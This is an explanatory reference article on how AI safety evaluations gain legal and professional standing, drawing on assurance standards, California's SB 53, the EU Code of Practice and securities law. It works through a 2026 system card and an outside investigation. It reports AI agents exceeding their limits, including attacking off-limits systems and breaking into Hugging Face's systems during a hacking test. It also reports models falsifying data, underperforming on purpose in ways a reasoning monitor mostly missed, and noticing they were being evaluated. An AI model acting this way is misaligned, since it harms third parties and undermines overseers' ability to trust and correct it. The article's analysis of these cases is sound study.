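# The legal and professional standing of AI safety evaluations used for release, regulatory filings and insurance

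## What makes a safety evaluation a formal report

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing, used to judge the system's risk. In some evaluations, testers ask a model questions about pathogens to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. In others, they give the model hacking exercises or try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. These methods began as research, when a wrong result mostly misled other researchers.

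Companies, regulators and insurers now act on the same safety evaluation results. They can lose a good deal if a result is wrong, and they usually cannot rerun the test. How far they can hold the author accountable depends on the type of document that contains the result. Some of these documents are formal reports, but many are not. A formal report, as the term is used here, has stated criteria, named users and an accountable author who faces a sanction if the report is false or careless.

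### Who relies on a result, and for what

Release decisions at the leading AI companies typically involve two rounds of testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of those companies. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The executives who decide this are the first to rely on the results. If the capability tests wrongly put the model below the threshold, the company doesn't add the safeguards, and most of the resulting harm would fall on customers and on people who never used the model. Wrongly putting the model above the threshold wastes the company's time and money and keeps a useful product from its customers.

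Businesses that build on the model also rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, points out that the standard of care for deploying these systems is unsettled. A business may therefore learn only after an accident that a court considers its decision negligent.

Regulatory filings go to a public authority, and governments do not usually carry out audits themselves. An authority that accepts a wrong result may fail to act against a dangerous model. It also can't enforce its own rules, because it can't tell companies that comply from those that only report that they do.

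Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to accept a risk, on what terms and at what price. An insurer that relies on an evaluation that understates the risk will charge too little to cover the likely claims. Brundage and colleagues write that some insurers already exclude AI-related harm because they cannot characterise the risk. Without verified data, an insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, so it charges both the same price, which gives careful developers less reason to buy insurance than careless ones.

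### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, opinion

People use these five words loosely, but each means something different. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Giving a model 200 hacking tasks and counting its successes is an evaluation, regardless of who does it or how well. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified outside party systematically examines whether an organisation's claims, controls or conduct meet stated criteria.

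"Audit" is probably the most misused of the five terms. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, compare AI audits with aerospace audits, which have independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so that a claim about a whole system needs a test of the whole system. Citing Birhane and colleagues, they note that what people call AI audits often lack independent oversight. Of the 58 documents they reviewed on audits of integrated AI systems, nearly two-thirds propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. The evidence also often comes from the wrong level. In a count they cite, over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

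The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines certification as third-party attestation, according to *Certification*, a page from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association. An attestation is a formal statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. A note in Gaia-X's *Attestation* adds that such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. The requirements also may not directly concern a model's behaviour. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for AI management systems, so a company could be certified under it and still release a model with dangerous hacking skills. UKAS, the British accreditation body, is developing accreditation for certifiers who work with that standard.

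A professional opinion is a judgement from someone whose profession sets standards of competence and can discipline its members. AI evaluators have no such profession. The British trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that the field has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK government considered registering individuals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms, and gave priority to registering individuals.

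### What accountants require of an assurance report

Accountants have a general standard for outside reports on matters other than past financial statements, and it extends to subjects such as sustainability and compliance with law. The standard is ISAE 3000, the work of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National bodies issue their own editions, among them the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). It governs assurance engagements, in which a practitioner gathers evidence and gives a written conclusion, against stated criteria, for people other than the party under examination. The framework in the IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 3* (2021) gives such an engagement five elements:

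- Three parties: the responsible party, who answers for the thing under examination (for an AI model, its developer); the practitioner; and the intended users, whom the practitioner expects to use the report. The developer may be one of the users but not the only one.
- An appropriate subject matter, such as a model's hacking ability or a company's security controls.
- Suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the users can consult.
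- Evidence, sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality.
- A written report. Among other things it needs an addressee, the criteria, any significant limits of the measurement, a summary of the work, a conclusion, a date and the practitioner's signature.

The intended users of a report can belong to the same organisation as the people responsible for what it covers. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of a board that wants assurance about operations that management is responsible for. Similarly, an AI developer's directors could commission a report on their own safety team.

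Criteria are likely to cause AI evaluators the most trouble. ISAE 3000 gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator counts the complaints a company resolved, another counts repeat purchases, and they reach different results about the same company. Similarly, a pathogen quiz may measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that frontier capability evaluations lack technical standards and that this makes results hard to compare.

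The standard also allows two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone else, often the responsible party, makes the measurement and the practitioner checks it. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also makes the measurement. An auditor who reviews a developer's own test scores is doing attestation work, while a laboratory that runs its own tests and reports on them against criteria is closer to a direct engagement. Much commissioned testing instead resembles what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, where the client and the practitioner agree on the steps in advance and the practitioner reports the factual findings without a conclusion. The IAASB wants practitioners to keep such reports clearly distinct from assurance reports and not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in them.

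Practitioners under ISAE 3000 do not have to be accountants, but those who are not must identify in their reports the ethical and quality-control requirements they follow. These requirements must be at least as demanding as the accountants' own. This may be the hardest condition for an AI testing laboratory to meet, because no professional body exists to write such requirements.

The practitioner also has to decide how much assurance to give. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states positively that the developer's account of its test results is, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that nothing has come to light to suggest a material misstatement. A limited assurance engagement might consist largely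 of interviewing the developer's staff and comparing the scores with those of earlier models. A reasonable assurance engagement would examine the developer's internal controls, including whether staff could discard failed runs, and would probably include rerunning a sample of the tests.

Limited assurance can range from a level that raises users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount to one just short of reasonable assurance. The report must therefore summarise the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. If a wrong conclusion would hurt users badly enough, reasonable assurance may be the only meaningful level. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A practitioner cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance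 merely because they could not get enough evidence for reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for frontier AI, the AI Assurance Levels.

### A working test in five questions

No statute or standard lists the following questions together. They are this reference's own working test for how much standing a safety evaluation has.

1. Does a law or contract call for the report? If not, the author can drop it, delay it or change its form at will.
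2. Are its criteria stated? Without them nobody can show that the conclusion is wrong.
3. Does a named person answer for it? A signature gives users, courts and professional bodies someone to question.
4. Are its users and purpose identified? A test that is good enough for a research comparison may be far too weak for an insurance policy.
5. Is there a sanction if it is false or careless? The sanction might be a fine, a claim for damages, or the loss of a licence.

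The answers come in degrees, and a document can do well on some questions and badly on others. A report that follows ISAE 3000 will have criteria, a signature and an addressee, but the standard cannot create a legal duty to commission the report, and most of the sanction must also come from elsewhere. According to the IAASB, the lack of a restriction on a report's use does not in itself create a legal responsibility to its readers. Whether such a responsibility exists depends on the circumstances and the jurisdiction, and courts have mostly worked it out in cases about accountants.

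### One result in three documents

In a hypothetical case, a university group gives a model 200 computer-intrusion tasks, the model completes 18 (9%), and the group posts the result in a preprint. The model's developer, whose safety policy requires extra safeguards at 10%, then cites the figure in its system card, the document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Later, an insurer makes its cover conditional on a signed audit report, and the auditor examines the same 200 runs.

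| | Preprint | System card | Signed audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or contract calls for it? | No | Perhaps, depending on where the developer operates | Yes, the insurance contract |
| Criteria stated? | A method, but no pass mark | The developer's 10% threshold | The threshold, plus rules for scoring and repeat attempts |
| Named person answers? | The authors, with their reputations | The company, but no individual | The partner who signs |
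| Users and purpose identified? | Neither | The purpose, but not the users | The insurer, for one policy |
| Sanction? | Correction or retraction | Only where a law on false statements applies | A contract claim or professional discipline |

Authorship of a preprint creates little accountability, even when the work is careful. *Frontier AI Auditing* has dozens of authors, and according to its title page, being listed does not imply endorsement of every claim, except for the corresponding author. This is reasonable for a long policy paper, but an insurer could not accept the same arrangement from an auditor.

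The university group reported a measurement of 9%, and the developer now cites it in the system card to support a claim that the model can be released without extra safeguards. Brundage and colleagues observe that system cards frequently refer to third-party benchmarks and findings. The finding gains standing because a company has publicly based a decision on it, although the researchers may never have meant their test to support that decision.

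The auditor signs the finding under a contract and is answerable for it, but the evidence is still 18 successes in 200 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to about 14%, which includes the 10% threshold. Researchers can report that uncertainty in a sentence of a preprint, but the auditor has to check what the criterion covers. If it is the model's score on these 200 tasks, the auditor can go through the logs and confirm the count. If it is the model's success rate on intrusion tasks in general, 18 out of 200 is not enough to conclude that the rate is below 10%, and the auditor has to obtain more evidence, qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

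### Accuracy and independence

Whoever signs such a report has two duties that people often confuse. They must do the work with care (accuracy), and they must be free to report whatever it shows, without financial, personal or practical ties to the developer that could sway their judgement (independence). The accountants' ethics code, on which ISAE 3000 relies, treats these duties separately. It lists professional competence and due care as one principle and objectivity as another, and it has a distinct set of standards for independence.

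Checking whether an evaluation was done carefully requires re-examining the test itself. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who repeat an evaluation often find implementation errors, biased scoring, or scores that shift with small changes in the wording of a prompt. These faults can occur even when the evaluator has no conflict of interest.

Checking an evaluator's independence means reading the contract and finding out who pays. The accountants' code names five threats to independence: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. It requires independence in appearance as well as in mind. A developer's own safety team may be the most competent group available and still fail this test. Brundage and colleagues describe how such teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. Outside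 evaluators may also lack independence, because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, as Brundage and colleagues also note. ISAE 3000 partly addresses this by requiring practitioners to refuse an engagement if they expect the client's limits on scope to prevent any conclusion, unless the law requires them to accept it.

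Doing well on one duty does not make up for failing the other. If an auditor owns shares in the developer, the insurer no longer has a good reason to take the auditor's count on trust, even if all 18 successes were counted correctly. The insurer hired an auditor to avoid counting them itself.

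## Developers' own safety reports in release decisions and official filings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card on 3 September 2026. The card reports the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release. It can also serve as a legal filing, because California accepts a system card as the safety report its law requires. OpenAI chose most of the tests and set the pass marks itself, so outsiders depend mainly on laws against false statements to hold the company to what it wrote. California, EU and US securities law all include such rules, but they cover different statements and require different degrees of fault.

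### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to do AI research). If a model reaches the High threshold or the more serious Critical threshold in any of these areas, OpenAI must add safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

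A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The first public notice that Astra might qualify came on 7 August, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did qualify.

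Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench contributed less to that finding than one might expect. ExploitBench is a public test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, on which Astra's best success rate was 31.5%.

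OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, without giving it ideas or directions along the way. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In the operating system trial, it took control within 12 hours. These trials match the framework's definition much more closely than a benchmark score does, but they cover only a few targets, and the definition uses the word "many".

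The Critical rating imposed conditions on both the release and OpenAI's internal work. The company therefore paused jobs that did not meet the new safeguards and kept the model from wider use among staff until it had passed alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions. For the public release, OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with vetted security teams to get access later. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

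In biology, the decision rested on eight main tests. Four concern the High threshold (helping novices create known threats) and four concern the Critical threshold (helping experts create new ones).

| Test | Astra's result | Result with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| High: errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
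| High: unwritten laboratory know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| High: errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| Critical: packaging of altered virus shells | 0.528 | – | 0.600 |
| Critical: effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | – | 0.60 |
| Critical: entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.45 | – | 0.75 |
| Critical: evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | – | 9.40 |

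Astra passed three of the four High thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. One of those passes depends on counting every refusal as a correct answer, because Astra declined to answer many of the know-how questions and its score would not otherwise exceed 80%. OpenAI counts refusals this way because its safety training could otherwise make a dangerous model look ignorant, which is sensible for a test of this kind. The company also thinks two of the tests Astra passed may now be too easy to tell strong models apart.

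OpenAI's Critical thresholds have a weaker basis than its High thresholds, which it mostly took from the scores of human experts. For three of the four Critical tests, OpenAI concedes that setting a threshold is difficult and calls its figures preliminary. It drew on staff discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them. If the threshold on the protein test had been 0.40 instead of 0.60, Astra would have reached it. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 would have to decide whether such criteria are suitable before checking any of the scores.

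A result below a threshold is also reliable only if the model did its best. OpenAI tested whether it could detect deliberate underperformance by telling Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact. A program that monitored the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment gives no sign that it held back in the real tests. The possibility that it did casts much more doubt on the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology than on the finding that it is Critical in hacking, since a model can't demonstrate a skill it lacks.

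After the tests, OpenAI staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card summarizes the internal report for the public. Customers and insurers therefore see less than the people who approved the launch, and the summary they see carries the company's name rather than an individual's signature.

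### Outside testing of Astra

OpenAI's card includes findings from several outside groups that tested Astra before its release. Irregular, a security company, gave the model 226 tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks. OpenAI could have cited these results to argue against the Critical rating, but it gave more weight to its own trials.

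The outside evidence on Astra's alignment is harder to interpret. OpenAI's headline claim is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's own test, which used nearly impossible hacking tasks, Sol attacked off-limits systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Astra in a similar situation, a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much Astra's behavior was due to Astra suspecting that the exercise was simulated.

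Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Given this and the short testing time, Apollo did not consider low rates of bad behaviour to be substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

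Other groups tested the safeguards. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a testing company, estimated an 8.5% chance that hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files would succeed within 15 attempts, down from 27.0%. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

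This is a good deal of testing, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing caveats that weaken its own headline claim. But each group reports only on particular tests, which it ran with the access and time OpenAI gave it. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards good enough for release, and an insurer who wants an outside opinion on that judgement won't find one in the test results.

Readers also need to check which version of the card they have. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and it removed a chart that had caused confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI disclosed and dated these changes, but a customer who chose the model on 4 September did not have the corrected card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter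 page from launch day, repeats the claim about better alignment but omits the card's sentence on the limits created by Astra's awareness of testing. Whether such a difference matters legally depends on the rules for misleading statements.

### SB 53 and false statements about catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

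For large developers, the transparency report must include the results of the catastrophic-risk assessments that their frameworks call for, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. It must also describe other steps taken under the framework and, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can report that, whereas Illinois requires an outside audit every year. Under the statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer may publish all this inside a larger document such as a system card. The ban on false statements applies to the report's contents whichever form it takes.

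Large developers send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, generally within 15 days. Examples include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown (2025), also a law firm, notes that deception doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI therefore did not have to report Astra's concealed errors on the quiz as an incident, although they belong in an honest assessment of the model.

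Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

*California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. This definition very probably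 covers OpenAI's statement that Astra is below the Critical threshold in biology, but not its mistaken health scores. It is less clear whether it covers claims about stopping criminals who direct the model in a hack, because a human is then overseeing the attack. The rule about frameworks may still cover those claims, since OpenAI's framework requires those safeguards.

SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a fault in a testing program produces a wrong score, the exception should protect the company as long as its staff had checked the program with ordinary care. Honestly believing the score is not enough if the staff had ignored a colleague's warning about the fault, so SB 53 can penalise carelessness as well as lying. The statute doesn't say how much checking is reasonable, and AI testing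 has no settled professional standard that a court could apply.

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. That is modest for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause names only large developers, so smaller frontier developers are banned from making false statements but do not face this fine. A customer or insurer who lost money because of a false system card can't recover it under SB 53 and would need a claim under the general law of misrepresentation. The statute also does not require an officer to sign the report.

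New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow the Californian model but is stricter in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A specialised office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

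### Complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High in cybersecurity. As Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to keep models with high cyber risk from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

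OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, where it had explained that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs together with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the law requires very little, since a company may choose its own safety plan and only has to follow it and communicate honestly about it.

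If the Attorney General took up the complaint, the good-faith exception would probably not settle it. The exception covers statements, but the main accusation is that OpenAI did not follow its own framework, which is a separate violation. A court would have to interpret a policy that OpenAI's staff wrote for their own use, and decide whether the company can clarify an unclear rule in the same report announcing a model's release. Developers can protect themselves by writing precise frameworks, but also by promising less in them. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, and Fortune described an investigation only as a possibility.

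Other states have turned to consumer-protection law, which is older and broader. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the state court of Highlands County, according to the caption of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the dangers of ChatGPT, Fortune (2026) reported. The state has yet to prove these allegations. The suit shows that a company officer can be named as a defendant personally, and that a state can sue over harm far below the catastrophic scale of SB 53.

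A developer could also face legal scrutiny over how it runs its tests, even if it publishes accurate scores. During a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State attorneys general (2026) then warned OpenAI, in a letter of 4 August 2026, that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The letter quotes press reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations running at once.

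### The Model Report in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, each signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

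A Model Report covers much of the same ground as a system card, but it has to contain a fuller argument for the release:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it and how it should behave;
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, with its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- an account of how it took the decision, including any part outsiders played;
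- the results of its risk assessment and tests, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs;
- a description of its safeguards and their limits;
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

The samples let officials read what a model wrote and judge whether the scoring was fair. The requirement to state when the argument would fail is also useful. For Astra, OpenAI might have to specify how much worse its monitoring could get before it would reconsider the release. Its system card warns that, if the decline continues, the company would soon be much less confident that it could detect misbehaviour, but a general warning is harder to enforce than a stated limit.

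The company must send the AI Office the report, without redactions unless national security law requires them, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim report with its justification for the release. It must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and generally at least every six months for the most capable models. The EU system gives the regulator more information than California's does, but it doesn't necessarily give customers or insurers more, because the public may see only a summary.

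The Code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. OpenAI could hardly have relied on this for Astra, the first model it rated Critical. A company can also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

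Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under Article 101 of the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, and also one that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission imposes the fine itself, subject to review by the Court of Justice, whereas California's Attorney General has to win a civil action first.

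The rule on misleading information is tied to Article 91, which lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Such a demand must warn of the fines for a wrong answer. A Model Report sent under the Code does not answer such a demand, so an error in it is less certain to trigger the rule directly. The Commission can instead formally request that the company confirm the disputed figures, or treat the defective report as evidence that the company failed to assess its risks properly. It may also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, under Article 92.

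### Safety claims in securities filings

US securities law gives investors a right to sue over false statements, which SB 53 does not give customers. A company that offers shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of those shares sue if the document contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers generally do not have to show that they read the document, and the company is liable even for an innocent mistake.

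The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Most general statements about safety, such as "safety is at the heart of our work", fail this test because they are too vague to base an investment on. A statement that a flagship model is below a company's Critical threshold is different, because a false finding in either direction could change what the company can sell and when. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted some of its functions because of a Critical finding.

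Section 11 applies to a system card only if the company includes the card's contents in its registration statement. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 covers false statements made in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies, so it can apply to a system card that investors rely on. But the investors must prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless, which is much harder than proving that a number was wrong.

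Many of the most important safety claims are opinions. OpenAI, for example, wrote that it *believes* Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The leading case on such statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company that supplied nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors argued that the statement had been false.

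The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if the sentence contains a false fact. For example, a company could be sued for stating "We believe the model is safe because it refused 91.5% of the attacks in our tests" if the true figure were 60% and the difference were material. The Court also recognised liability for leaving out material facts about how the company formed its opinion, if those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Its example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

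An AI developer would run a similar risk if it declared a model safe without testing it, or if it did not disclose an outside evaluator's finding that the tests proved little. OpenAI printed Apollo's doubts in the Astra card, so this accusation would be hard to sustain against the card as a whole. A registration statement that repeated only the sentence about better alignment would be easier to challenge. But companies do not have to disclose every disagreement. The Court thought that a single junior lawyer's doubts might not need a mention if six senior colleagues had approved the practice, and a court could take the same view of one dissenting tester on a large safety team.

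Under Section 11, directors, the officers who sign the registration statement and the banks that underwrite the offering can also be liable. Unlike the company, they can defend themselves by showing that they took proper care. Outside experts are liable only for the parts they prepared or certified. The statute lists accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". Section 7 requires the company to file an expert's written consent when it names the expert as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement or a report used with it. The SEC's Rule 436 also requires this consent when the company quotes or summarises an expert's report.

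It is unclear whether AI evaluators, who have no established profession, are experts in this sense. A court could reason that a specialist laboratory's name adds as much weight to a test result, in investors' eyes, as an engineer's name adds to a mine survey. A company can avoid the question by presenting the result as its own. Under SEC staff guidance on Rule 436, a company that merely used an outside report does not have to mention the report's author, but if it does, it should make clear whether the statement is the author's or its own.

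An evaluator asked for consent should look closely at the statement that will be attributed to it. To avoid liability, an expert must show that, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. Three days of testing may well support a statement that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one experiment, but would not support a statement that the model is honest, which Apollo was careful not to make.

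## METR's outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) behaved during the July 2026 hacking test in which the agents broke into Hugging Face. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was published on 26 August. METR is a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. The report deserves more professional weight than most outside testing because the researchers worked inside OpenAI, examined the agents' own records and explained at length where they might be wrong. But it has no legal status. OpenAI could have refused the investigation, and it had the right to remove non-public information from the report.

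### The terms of the work

METR investigated OpenAI's agents under an agreement the two organisations reached on 29 July, and no court or regulator appointed the investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR began work at OpenAI's premises that evening. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, joined them under a contract with METR. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

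The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six closely followed a proposal METR had already published, and covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. METR answered that it had, partly because an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets could not be hacked by the permitted method.

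The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. An insurer or regulator would probably care most about these topics, since they bear on whether a similar incident will happen. They would also have taken much longer to study. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

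OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with a copy of the message board the agents had used. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not test how it would have behaved under different instructions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

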